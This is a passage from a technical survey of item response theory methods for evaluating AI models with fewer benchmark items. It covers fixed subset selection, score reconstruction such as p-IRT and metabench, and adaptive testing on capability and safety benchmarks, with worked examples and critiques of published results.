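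The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single run but averaged only 86% on the strictest measure. The strictest measure inevitably widens score gaps somewhat, because one failure makes a whole family count as failed. It still seems to separate models better. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows more than fourfold, from 6.6 points to 29.4, while its margin of error grows only about threefold if the two models' errors are independent.

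The family score combines consistent failures with random ones. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes passed. Identifying the random failures requires repeated runs. GPT-6.2 Astra is very consistent and loses most of its points on about 11 questions that it gets wrong nearly every time.

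These failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a group of earlier models had failed it at least once in four runs. The questions also aren't easy for every model, since the weakest of the 18 got only 69% right on a single run. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Many of these questions would therefore discriminate well across a wide range of models, and a filter would remove them only if the calibration models were all near the top.

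Pruning near-duplicates can also remove a question that is much harder than the rest of its family. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three variants together had 11 failures in 324 runs. An evaluator who kept one question at random from that family would miss the difficult variant three times out of four.

Safety benchmarks also have many items that look dispensable. Land and Bikel removed 359 of RM-Bench's 1,050 easy safety items before fitting, nearly all because every text-generating model gave the same answer. Removing them was reasonable for estimating item parameters, but a developer would want to know if a new model failed some of these items.

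If a model fails 1% of the time on easy items, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An evaluator could run 100 easy items three times each and report the result separately from the ranking. It makes sense to choose these items at random from the easy ones, since their discrimination does little to predict which ones the next model will fail.

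## Choosing a fixed subset and reconstructing the full score

Once an evaluator has estimated the item properties, the simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to choose a subset once and run every later model on it. To rank models, the evaluator needs items that give a lot of information about ability. To estimate the full-benchmark score, the evaluator needs either items that resemble the whole benchmark, including the easy ones that nearly every model passes, or a way to correct for how the subset differs from it.

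### Choosing informative items

An item's Fisher information changes with ability, so a rule for a fixed subset has to combine its values at many abilities. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, compare several ways to do this. The simplest, total Fisher information, has three steps:

1. Fit a 2PL and estimate the ability θ_m of each calibration model m.
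2. For each item, add up the information over all the calibration models, Σ_m I(θ_m).
3. Keep the k items with the highest totals.

This rule scores each item separately, so it can choose items that are all informative about the same models. Suppose there are two calibration models, at θ = 0 and θ = 3, and many items of two kinds. Items with a = 2 and b = 0 have a total information of 1.01 across the two models, and items with a = 1 and b = 3 have a total of 0.30. A subset of four items will therefore contain only the first kind, which gives a standard error of ability of 0.5 for the weaker model and 5.0 for the stronger one.

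A greedy version avoids this by taking account of the items already in the subset. It starts with an empty subset and at each step adds the item that most reduces the sum of the standard errors,

Σ_m 1 / √(total information of the subset at θ_m).

In the example, the procedure first selects an item with difficulty b = 3, because the stronger model's ability would otherwise be barely measured. It ends with two items of each kind, giving standard errors of 0.69 and 1.39. A variant sorts the items into four groups by difficulty and selects from each group in turn.

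Spagliardi and colleagues tested these rules on safety benchmarks, where a safe response counts as a pass. They repeatedly left ten models out of the calibration and checked how well the subset ranked those ten.

| Selection rule | Anthropic Red Team, 51 of 1,000 items | AIR-Bench 2024, 6 of 5,694 items | AIR-Bench 2024, 38 of 5,694 items | WMDP biology, 78 of 1,273 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Fisher information | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
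| Greedy | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Greedy, by difficulty group | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Random items | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

*Average Spearman correlation with the full-benchmark ranking.*

On Anthropic Red Team, the total-information rule did worse than random items, and the greedy rule did clearly better. On AIR-Bench, selection helped a lot with six items and hardly at all with 38. The WMDP data covered only 29 models, which left 19 for calibration. SafetyBench had the same 29 models and 11,435 items. A random subset of more than 3,000 of those items reached 0.97, while the greedy one reached 0.82. The small number of calibration models is a plausible cause, though Spagliardi and colleagues didn't test it.

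*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) spreads the information over the ability range more directly. It divides the range into bands at quantiles of ability and, in each band, selects the unused item with the highest information, provided it exceeds a threshold. If no item in a band exceeds the threshold, none is selected, so the subset can contain fewer items than there are bands.

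### Choosing representative items

To estimate a score directly, an evaluator wants a few items and a weight for each such that the weighted share of right answers is close to the full-benchmark score. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, find them by clustering:

1. Fit a multidimensional 2PL and describe each item by its estimated parameters.
2. Use K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the items into K groups with similar parameters.
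3. From each group, keep the item closest to the group's average.
4. Weight that item by the group's share of the benchmark.

If a group contains 140 of 14,000 items, its representative gets a weight of 0.01, and the target model's answer to it counts for all 140.

A simpler option is to cluster the columns of the response matrix, which groups items that the same calibration models passed. This needs no item response model, but it relies on the target model having the same pattern of successes as the calibration models. Polo and colleagues tried both methods on 40 models that developers had specialized for fields such as code, biology and finance. The error rose noticeably for column clustering and only slightly for clustering on item parameters.

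Difficulty alone can also define the groups. She and Lin fit a Rasch model, sort the items by difficulty, cut the list into k equal strata and keep the item nearest each stratum's median difficulty. Each kept item's weight is again its stratum's share of the benchmark. On their production agent, this method was more accurate than clustering on item parameters at most subset sizes.

Even a perfectly representative subset improves on random sampling only up to a point. The variance of one answer to a random item splits into two parts:

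p(1 − p) = average of P(1 − P) + variance of P across items,

where P is the model's pass probability on each item and p is the average of P. Good strata remove the second part, the differences between items. They can't remove the first, which is the luck in each answer.

In an invented benchmark, 60% of the items have b = −2, 30% have b = 0 and 10% have b = 2, all with a = 1. For a model at θ = 0, the variance within difficulty levels is 0.149 and the variance between them is 0.065. Stratifying a 100-item sample by difficulty lowers the standard error of the score from 4.6 points to 3.9. If every item had a = 3, the drop would be larger, from 4.3 points to 2.8, because difficulty would then nearly determine whether the model passes the easy and hard items.

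| Selection rule | Main aim | How to estimate the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Total Fisher information | Ranking | From the estimated ability |
| Greedy reduction of standard errors | Ranking | From the estimated ability |
| One informative item per ability band | Measuring ability across the whole range | Regression on the estimated ability |
| Clusters of similar items | Full-benchmark score | Weighted share of right answers |
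| Equal strata of difficulty | Full-benchmark score | Weighted share of right answers |

### Why raw accuracy on informative items is biased

A model's expected accuracy on a subset is its average pass probability on those items. This equals its expected score on the full benchmark only if the subset is, on average, as easy for that model as the whole benchmark. Under the Rasch model and the 2PL, an item gives the most information when the pass probability is 50%. A subset of items whose difficulty matches a model's ability will therefore tend to give it a score near 50%, even if it scores 80% on the full benchmark.

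In the invented benchmark, items with b = 0 are the most informative for a model at θ = 0. The table shows what happens if an evaluator runs only those items.

| Ability θ | Expected full-benchmark score | Expected accuracy on the items with b = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 52.4% | 26.9% | −25.5 points |
| 0 | 69.0% | 50.0% | −19.0 points |
| 1 | 81.8% | 73.1% | −8.7 points |
| 2 | 90.3% | 88.1% | −2.3 points |

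The models stay in the right order, but every score is too low, and the gap between the models with abilities 0 and 1 grows from 13 points to 23. Running more items with b = 0 reduces the random error in these scores but doesn't correct the bias.

Dhar and colleagues measured this bias in their study of translated benchmarks, where they kept the half of the items with the most information at θ = 0. On MMLU, accuracy on the items chosen with the Rasch model was about 6 points too low, and accuracy on those chosen with the 2PL was about 8 points too high. For models left out of the fitting, accuracy was 10 points too high with the 2PL and 18 points too high with the 3PL.

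Dhar and colleagues attribute the low scores to most MMLU items being easier than b = 0 for these models. The 2PL also weights information by the square of the discrimination, which favoured items the models mostly passed. The sign of the bias thus depends on both the benchmark and the item response model, so an evaluator can't correct it by adding a standard amount.

These subsets were also less accurate than random ones, even though they kept half the items. A typical MMLU subset had 33 questions from one subject area in one language. A random half of that size would have a mean absolute error of at most about 5 points. The error was 9.8 points for the Rasch subsets and 11.7 for the 2PL subsets.

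### Discrimination, difficulty and translation

The same study shows that discrimination can make even the ranking worse.

| Items chosen by | Maths, same language | MMLU, same language | Maths, other languages | MMLU, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch information | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.877 |
| 2PL, difficulty only | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.960 | 0.795 |
| 2PL, difficulty and discrimination | 0.953 | 0.831 | 0.962 | 0.777 |
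| 3PL, all parameters | 0.951 | 0.691 | 0.959 | 0.729 |

*Median Spearman correlation between accuracy on the subset and on the full benchmark, for models left out of the fitting. Within one language, random items reach about 0.96 on maths and 0.70 on MMLU.*

The Rasch subsets ranked the models on MMLU almost perfectly but understated their scores, probably because nearly every model gave the same result on the half of the items left out. The MMLU ranking got worse with each added parameter, until the 3PL subsets were no better than random ones.

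Dhar and colleagues argue that discrimination reflects quirks of wording in each language. That may explain why 2PL subsets transfer badly between languages, but not why they do worse within one language. Selection probably also favoured items whose discrimination was overestimated, because the fit used answers from only about 80 models. Selecting items for a single target ability is another weakness. On the maths questions, the 2PL halves chosen for θ = −1 and θ = 1 shared only about 38% of their items, fewer than two random halves would.

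Evaluators may not need item response theory to get the Rasch result. Dhar and colleagues report in a footnote that choosing items by average accuracy worked just as well across languages, with correlations of 0.954 on maths and 0.879 on MMLU.

They also looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when an item is easier or harder in translation than the overall difficulty of the language would predict. They used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as linking items, to put English and each of the other languages on one scale. Among the remaining items, 48% of the maths questions and 32% of the MMLU questions had shifted significantly in difficulty. In Swahili, 69% of the MMLU questions had. Averaged over all the tested items, the shift changed the pass probability by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty.

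The evidence for their advice to trust science questions more than others is mixed. Difficulty ranks agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, but STEM questions also had the highest share of significant shifts on MMLU, at 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities. An evaluator who reuses an English subset in another language should therefore check the individual items. All the models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading models.

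### Filling in the items that were not run

Item response theory can turn answers on an unrepresentative subset into an estimate of the full score. Polo and colleagues call their method p-IRT, short for performance-IRT. It keeps the item parameters fixed and has three steps:

1. Run the target model on the subset and find the ability θ̂ that makes its answers most likely.
2. For every item it didn't run, calculate the pass probability P(θ̂).
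3. Add the observed results to these probabilities and divide by the number of items, N.

As a formula,

p-IRT score = (Σ xᵢ over items run + Σ Pᵢ(θ̂) over items not run) / N.

Suppose the invented benchmark has 1,000 items: 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard. To keep the arithmetic short, the subset has one item of each kind. The target model passes the easy and medium items and fails the hard one. Under the Rasch model, the most likely ability is the one at which the three pass probabilities add up to 2, the number of items passed. That gives θ̂ = 1.11.

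| Items | Number not run | Pass probability at θ̂ | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, b = −2 | 599 | 0.957 | 573.4 |
| Medium, b = 0 | 299 | 0.752 | 224.8 |
| Hard, b = 2 | 99 | 0.291 | 28.8 |

Adding the two observed passes gives 829 right answers out of 1,000, or 82.9%. The weighted subset mean is higher, at 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 90%, because it counts every medium item as a pass.

If the item curves are right, reconstruction works best with informative items. For the model at θ = 0, 100 medium items would give the reconstructed score a standard error of about 3.0 points, compared with 3.9 for 100 representative items and 4.6 for 100 random ones. But the score then depends heavily on the curves of items that the target model is not given. If the easy items had b = −1.5 instead of −2, the reconstructed score would be 3.8 points too high, and adding more medium items would not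 reveal the error.

Polo and colleagues hedge against such errors with a generalized version, gp-IRT, which blends the two estimates:

gp-IRT score = λ × Σ wᵢxᵢ + (1 − λ) × p-IRT score.

Here wᵢ is the weight of each representative item. The blending weight λ is

λ = B² / (v/(4n) + B²),

where n is the number of items run, v is the average variance of a model's right-or-wrong answers, and B is the typical error of p-IRT. To estimate B, they fit the item parameters on half of the calibration models. They then estimate the abilities of the other half from half of the items and predict their scores on the rest. B is the average absolute error of those predictions.

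With v = 0.16 and B = 3 points, λ is 0.06 for three items, and the blended score in the example is 83.3%. With 100 items, λ rises to 0.69, so most of the weight is on the observed answers. λ grows with the subset because adding items reduces the luck in the weighted mean but not the errors in the item curves.

The formula for λ is a rough guide. The 4 is a default that assumes representative items halve the standard error of a random sample, and the formula omits it when the items are a random sample. The derivation also assumes that the p-IRT score has no sampling error. But in the three-item example, the standard error of θ̂ is 1.5, and abilities one standard error below and above the estimate imply scores of 63% and 94%. Polo and colleagues can partly justify this assumption when they estimate ability from several benchmarks at once. An evaluator with one small subset should report a wider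 margin of error than the formula suggests.

Scores that aren't simply right or wrong are first converted to right or wrong using a cutoff, chosen so that the share of scores above it matches the average score. The same model is then fit to the converted scores.

### The results from 2024

Polo and colleagues tested these methods on 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran for openly available models. They used three quarters of the models for calibration. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 items, the average error was under 2 points, even when the test set was the newest quarter of the models. When they split the models at random, the error was at most 4 points for all but one very weak model. The methods did better than random selection, which by the formula for random samples would need about 340 items to reach an average error of 2 points at 70%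 accuracy.

That result is now dated, because the newest models in the test came out in January 2024. Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in capability could cause larger errors, and they recommended updating the items and their parameters from time to time.

Kipnis and colleagues doubted the statistics behind it because the item response models had up to 15 dimensions. A 15-dimensional 2PL model estimates 16 parameters for each item, here from about 296 answers. The objection is sound for interpreting the parameters, but it matters less for prediction, because the prediction errors were measured on models left out of the fitting.

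Kipnis and colleagues used answers from many more models, over 5,000 from the same leaderboard, on 28,632 items from six benchmarks. Their ability scales were one-dimensional. They first removed items that more than 95% of models passed, items with almost no variance, and items whose correlation with the total score was near zero. For each benchmark, they then drew 10,000 random samples of each size they considered and kept the 350-item sample that best predicted the full score on a validation set. They fit item response models only after this reduction, which kept the number of models per item parameter high, and then picked one informative item per ability band.

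The final version of metabench has 858 items, 3% of the original number. It reconstructs scores by regression instead of p-IRT. A smooth curve, fitted on the calibration models, converts the estimated ability and the raw subset accuracy into a full-benchmark score. Because the curve captures how subset and full scores relate, it can correct the bias in raw accuracy without correct pass probabilities for every missing item.

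| Benchmark | Items kept | Error from its own items | Best of 10,000 random subsets | Error using all six subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 145 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| GSM8K | 237 | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.56 |
| HellaSwag | 93 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | 96 | 1.74 | 1.91 | 1.43 |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.10 |
| WinoGrande | 133 | 1.66 | 1.89 | 1.20 |

*Root mean square errors in percentage points, on models left out of the fitting. This measure weights large errors more heavily than the mean absolute error does.*

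The fairest comparison is between the two middle error columns, since both use one benchmark's items and the same kind of regression. The selected items beat every random subset on five benchmarks and 98.7% of random subsets on GSM8K. That is a demanding test, but the margins over the best random subset are small. Random subsets of up to 200 items were also generally accurate, with median errors below 3 points.

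Using all six subsets reduces the error further because the benchmarks correlate strongly. The average error is then 1.24 points per benchmark and 0.58 points for the overall average. However, an evaluator who wants only the MMLU score would have to run all 858 items to get the lower error.

A subset this small is also easier to memorize, so Kipnis and colleagues made a second version with different items. Training three Llama models on the first version raised their scores on it by 5.8 to 8.1 points, but raised their scores on the second by only 0.4 to 3.3 points.

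Few benchmarks have answers from thousands of models. *MINCE* (2026) uses only seven calibration models in its main setting. It simulates subsets of different sizes to find how large one must be for its raw accuracy to come close to the full score, without fitting item curves.

### When a dozen models choose the items

Zhou and colleagues presented their method, PSN-IRT, at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. It uses one neural network to estimate each AI model's ability and another to estimate each item's four parameters. Zhou and colleagues estimated the item parameters from only 12 models' answers to 41,871 items.

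The ranking of seven strong models on 1,000 items chosen by Fisher information disagreed with the human-preference ranking on only one of the 21 pairs of models. The rankings on the full set and on a random set of 1,000 items each disagreed with it on eight.

The advantage almost disappears when the comparison includes weaker models. Kendall's tau is then 0.69 for the selected items and 0.64 for the full set. These values imply ten models and 45 pairs, of which the selected items reversed seven and the full set eight. If the same 1,000 items produced both results, at least six of their seven reversals involved a weaker model, while the full set ordered all those pairs correctly. The selection would then have improved the order at the top but worsened it further down.

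A follow-up, *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, repeated the selection with the same 12 models and 29,309 of the items, but judged it by a different standard, the ability ranking from the full set of items. It also represented the uncertainty in each ability and item difficulty with a normal distribution. With this uncertainty included, it separated only two of the 66 pairs of models with at least 95% confidence.

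The paper compares two criteria for selecting items. The first is Fisher information at the estimated parameters, which is almost zero for many items. It was below 0.0001 for 44% of items at the median ability and for 88% at the strongest model's ability. The second criterion averages the information over each item's plausible difficulties, which makes it much more stable.

| Items | Fisher information at the estimates | Averaged Fisher information | Random items |
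|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78–0.79 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.83 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.86–0.88 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.86–0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89–0.90 |

*Kendall's tau with the full ranking when accuracy on the subset ranks the models. The ranges cover two separate sets of random draws.*

Averaging helped at every size from 100 items up, but neither criterion reliably beat random items. The paper also ranked the models by re-estimated ability, which should suit Fisher selection better, but random items did better in every comparison. At 1,000 items, random selection reached at least 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the averaged criterion and 0.66 for the criterion without averaging.

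*Laplace-PSN-IRT* attributes this to the full ranking used for comparison, which comes from the same fitted parameters that score the subsets, so almost any reasonable subset can recover it. That explains why random items did well, but not why the selected ones did worse. An evaluator trying to reproduce the full benchmark's result with these 12 models would have done better to draw the items at random.

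## Adaptive testing

A fixed subset gives every model the same items, so most models get some that are far too easy or too hard for them. Adaptive testing instead chooses each model's next item based on its answers so far, in the hope of measuring its ability precisely with very few items.

### The loop

The evaluator needs a bank of items whose parameters come from a set of calibration models. The test then runs as follows:

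1. Start with a prior for the target model's ability, usually a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Run the unused item that has the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate.
3. Update the estimate with the answer.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The estimate needs a prior because, when a model has answered only one item and passed it, the likelihood keeps rising with θ and has no maximum. In the invented test below, a Rasch bank has an item at every difficulty, and each estimate is the most likely ability given the prior and the answers.

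| Item's difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Pass | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | Pass | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 0.74 | Fail | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 0.45 | Pass | 0.70 | 0.71 |

These standard errors include the prior, which adds one unit of information, as much as four perfectly matched Rasch items. Much of the apparent precision of very short tests therefore comes from the prior, which pulls every model's estimated ability towards the average.

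Adaptive tests differ in how they choose the first item and when they stop. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers medical benchmarks, picks the first item at random and includes tests that stop after a set number of items, from 50 to 500. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), Li, Tang and colleagues start with the item whose difficulty is closest to zero and stop when the standard error reaches a chosen level, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

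### What ten items can measure

Under the Rasch model, an item gives at most 0.25 units of information, and only when the AI model has a 50% chance of passing it. The total after n items is at most n/4, so unless a prior adds information, the standard error of the ability estimate can't fall below 2/√n. That limit is 0.63 after 10 items and 0.20 after 100, however the evaluator chooses them. Under the 2PL, the limit is 2/(a√n), where a is the items' discrimination, so doubling the discrimination halves the limit.

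| Items | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

*Smallest possible standard error of ability, if every item perfectly matches the model.*

An error of 0.63 matters more when the models' abilities are closer together. If their abilities have a standard deviation of 1, estimates from ten items correlate with true ability at 0.85 at best when a = 1 and 0.95 at best when a = 2. Among leading models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 0.3, these maximum correlations fall to 0.43 and 0.69. Whether ten items are enough therefore depends on the item bank and the models being tested.

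The limit is also useful for checking published results. Li and colleagues calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, their strictest setting stopped at a standard error of 0.1 after 41 items on average. Reaching that standard error with 41 items requires discriminations of about 3.1, even if every item's difficulty perfectly matches the model's ability. A standard error of 0.1 should also mean an average error of about 0.08, but the estimates differed from the full-bank ability by 0.157 on average. The average error was 0.155 on WinoGrande, another reasoning test, and 0.064 on TruthfulQA. One likely reason for the two larger errors is that the algorithm kept choosing items whose discriminations were overestimated, so it stopped too early.

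### Models still in training

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the adaptive testing loop to models in pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns to predict text. Adaptive testing suits this phase well because a model starts out answering little better than chance and becomes competent, so no fixed subset of questions has the right difficulty throughout.

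They fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, using 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each, a checkpoint being a copy of the model saved partway through training. They judged the results in three ways:

- Rank distance is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another that tests the same capability.
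- Total variation adds up all the rises and falls in a model's training curve and divides them by its net change. A curve that only ever rises scores about 1.
- The rank correlation compares the order of the checkpoints with the order of their scores.

| Items and scoring | Rank distance | Total variation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random items, accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| 100 random items, ability | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
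| tinyBenchmarks, about 100 fixed items | 9.8 | 30.5 | 0.69 |
| 100 adaptive items, ability | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| metabench, about 143 fixed items | 8.7 | 17.9 | 0.79 |
| About 143 adaptive items, ability | 8.6 | 5.5 | 0.85 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance comes from scoring by ability instead of accuracy, which doesn't require adaptive testing. The smoother curves come mainly from the choice of items. Compared with metabench, adaptive testing barely improved rank distance but cut total variation by more than two-thirds.

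The table also bears on a 2024 criticism by Lovish Madaan and colleagues that item response theory makes benchmark results noisier. Hofmann and colleagues likewise found that curves from tinyBenchmarks varied more than those from random items, but they attribute this to its fixed subsets rather than to the theory.

Adaptive testing helped most where accuracy had stopped rising. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items showed no clear upward trend, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptive items kept rising. Adaptive tests also included almost no mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 known errors per 100 items on MMLU, compared with 0.75 for random tests of the same length.

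A developer who wants to know whether training is still working would find these results persuasive. They are weaker evidence of how well adaptive testing recovers the full-benchmark score, because none of the three measures uses that score as its target. Developers also hope to see a smooth upward curve, which would be misleading if the model had stopped improving.

The number of items an adaptive test needs to reach a set precision can vary considerably. Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test once the standard error fell below the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For one model on HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

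### Adaptive testing in HELM

Stanford has built adaptive testing into HELM using the Rasch model, and has released question difficulties for 22 datasets. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, the paper behind it, covers 172 language models and 217,268 questions. It uses the Rasch model because the 2PL and 3PL predicted held-out answers no better, probably because there were too few language models to estimate the extra parameters.

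An adaptive test needs a large bank, or it soon runs out of items near the model's ability. To reduce the work of calibrating such a bank, the HELM paper predicts each question's difficulty from its text. It also trains a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. For each request, this generator writes 64 candidates and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest. On a safety benchmark, abilities estimated from generated questions correlated at 0.81 with those estimated from the original questions, but across only eight models, none of them used in calibration.

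Adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions than random testing on average, and up to 86% fewer. These figures come from 200 simulated test-takers with abilities drawn from a standard normal distribution, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works when real models violate the Rasch assumptions.

In one simulation, on AIR-Bench, the paper reports a reliability of 0.95 after 31 questions, which is also hard to reconcile with the Rasch limit. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, 31 perfectly matched questions give a reliability of at most 0.89, and reaching 0.95 takes at least 76 questions. The reported figure may be higher because the paper's formula divides by the variance of the estimated abilities, which a few extreme estimates can inflate.

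Stanford's announcement also reports a test on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which wasn't among the calibration models. It answered questions from Civil Comments, a dataset about toxic language. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection gave clearly smaller errors in the model's estimated ability than random selection did. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one dataset.

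### Scores between right and wrong

Summaries and translations usually get a score on a continuous scale instead of a pass or a fail. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend the loop to such scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They keep the Rasch curve for the expected score, μ = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))), and assume that actual scores follow a bell curve around it with variance

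σ² = kμ(1 − μ).

With k = 1, this is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. A smaller k means less noise. The information in one score is approximately μ(1 − μ)/k, so 1/√k is equivalent to the discrimination a. Across the nine combinations of dataset and metric, 1/√k averaged 3.17. At that value, ten perfectly matched items give a standard error of 0.20, the same as 100 perfectly matched right-or-wrong items with a = 1.

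Their method ranks several models at once. It computes the probability that one model is better than its neighbour in the ranking as

Φ((θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Testing continues only for neighbours whose order is still uncertain, and favours the cheaper model of the pair. If the budget runs out first, the method reports a tie.

Balkır and colleagues calibrated on 17 models and ranked four others, using five different sets of four. With a budget equal to about 20 items per model, the adaptive test's ranking had an average Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the full ranking. Random items with the same budget reached 0.62, and a fixed subset of items with high item-rest correlations reached 0.71. The fixed subset was best on four of the nine combinations, as many as the adaptive test. The case for adapting to each model is therefore weaker than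 the comparison with random items suggests.

The fixed subset did worse on unfamiliar models. The researchers calibrated on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen family and Amazon. The fixed subset averaged 0.63, against 0.76 for the adaptive test. It ranked the three models perfectly on five combinations but mostly backwards on both TruthfulQA metrics. These averages are rough because three models give only three pairs to order.

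The method's confident rankings of model pairs were correct 99% of the time, but it classified 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% in the full evaluation. On one TruthfulQA metric, it classified 98% of pairs as ties even though the items had a high discrimination of 2.68, because all the models scored within 0.7 points of each other.

Calibration also required 68 full runs, one for each of the 17 models at each of four temperature settings, which control the randomness of a model's answers. The adaptive test therefore requires less total testing than full runs only after about 70 evaluations.

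### Two studies of safety benchmarks

Researchers have also applied the loop to safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, in work for the UK AI Security Institute, collected answers from 192 models on eight such benchmarks. They repeatedly calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested the rest adaptively, using a regression to predict each tested model's full-benchmark score from its answers and estimated ability.

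About ten adaptive items gave good estimates on three of the eight benchmarks: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (which also tests refusals of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard. The error in the estimated score was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items, and the rankings correlated with those from the full benchmarks at 0.92 to 0.94. By the limit above, ten items with a = 1 would give a correlation of at most about 0.85 among models with a standard deviation of 1, so the chosen items must have discriminated considerably better, with roughly a = 1.6 or more.

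Adaptive selection's advantage over random selection shrinks quickly as the test gets longer. With 25 items, adaptive selection reduced error by 4% to 21%, but with 50, random selection matched or beat it on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a combined score across all eight, where random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

Spagliardi and colleagues ran Hofmann and colleagues' method on six safety benchmarks, alongside the fixed subsets described in the previous section.

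| Benchmark | Items run | Adaptive | Greedy fixed subset | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP biology | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

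*Average Spearman correlation with the full-benchmark ranking, for ten models left out of the calibration.*

The table shows each benchmark at the smallest size where adaptive testing reached 0.90, except SafetyBench, where it never did. Even at these sizes, which favour adaptive testing, it beat the greedy fixed subset by at most 0.05. Most of the gain over random items came from choosing informative items, not from adapting the choice to each model.

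Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to help most on benchmarks whose items vary widely in discrimination, because random selection would often miss the best ones. This held for AIR-Bench but not for SimpleSafety, which had one of the largest gains even though its items were the most uniform.

The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found random items just as good. They calibrated on 67 models, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had well over 100 and used priors to stabilize the discrimination estimates. The studies also used different versions of the benchmark, and one measured mainly score error while the other measured only ranking. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that ten items will work on HarmBench with a smaller calibration set.

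### Why percentages stop being comparable

Under the Rasch model, an adaptive test tries to select items that each target model has a 50% chance of passing. The percentage right therefore mostly shows how well the algorithm matched item difficulty to the model's ability. Models at θ = −1 and θ = 2 would both get about half their items right, although their full scores on the invented benchmark in the previous section would be 52% and 90%.

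The ability estimates stay comparable because they account for each item's difficulty. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* checked this by scoring a left-out model on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. The model's average score on a subset was often far from its average on the whole dataset, while the Rasch estimates stayed centred near the whole-dataset estimate. The paper also reports that a subset average predicts individual answers no better than chance, which is unavoidable because an average makes the same prediction for every question.

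In one simulation from *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026), eight security products faced different mixes of six types of attack. A weak product faced only easy attacks, and the best one faced mostly hard ones. The ranking by average success had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while a 2PL model recovered the true ranking perfectly. However, the 2PL model had an advantage because Kang generated the data from a 2PL model.

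To publish a percentage, an evaluator has to convert the ability back into an estimated full-benchmark score, for example with p-IRT. Li and colleagues did this on all five of their benchmarks. The table shows three of them, in the strictest setting of the test:

| Benchmark | Adaptive items | Score error, adaptive | Score error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
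| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

*Mean absolute errors in percentage points.*

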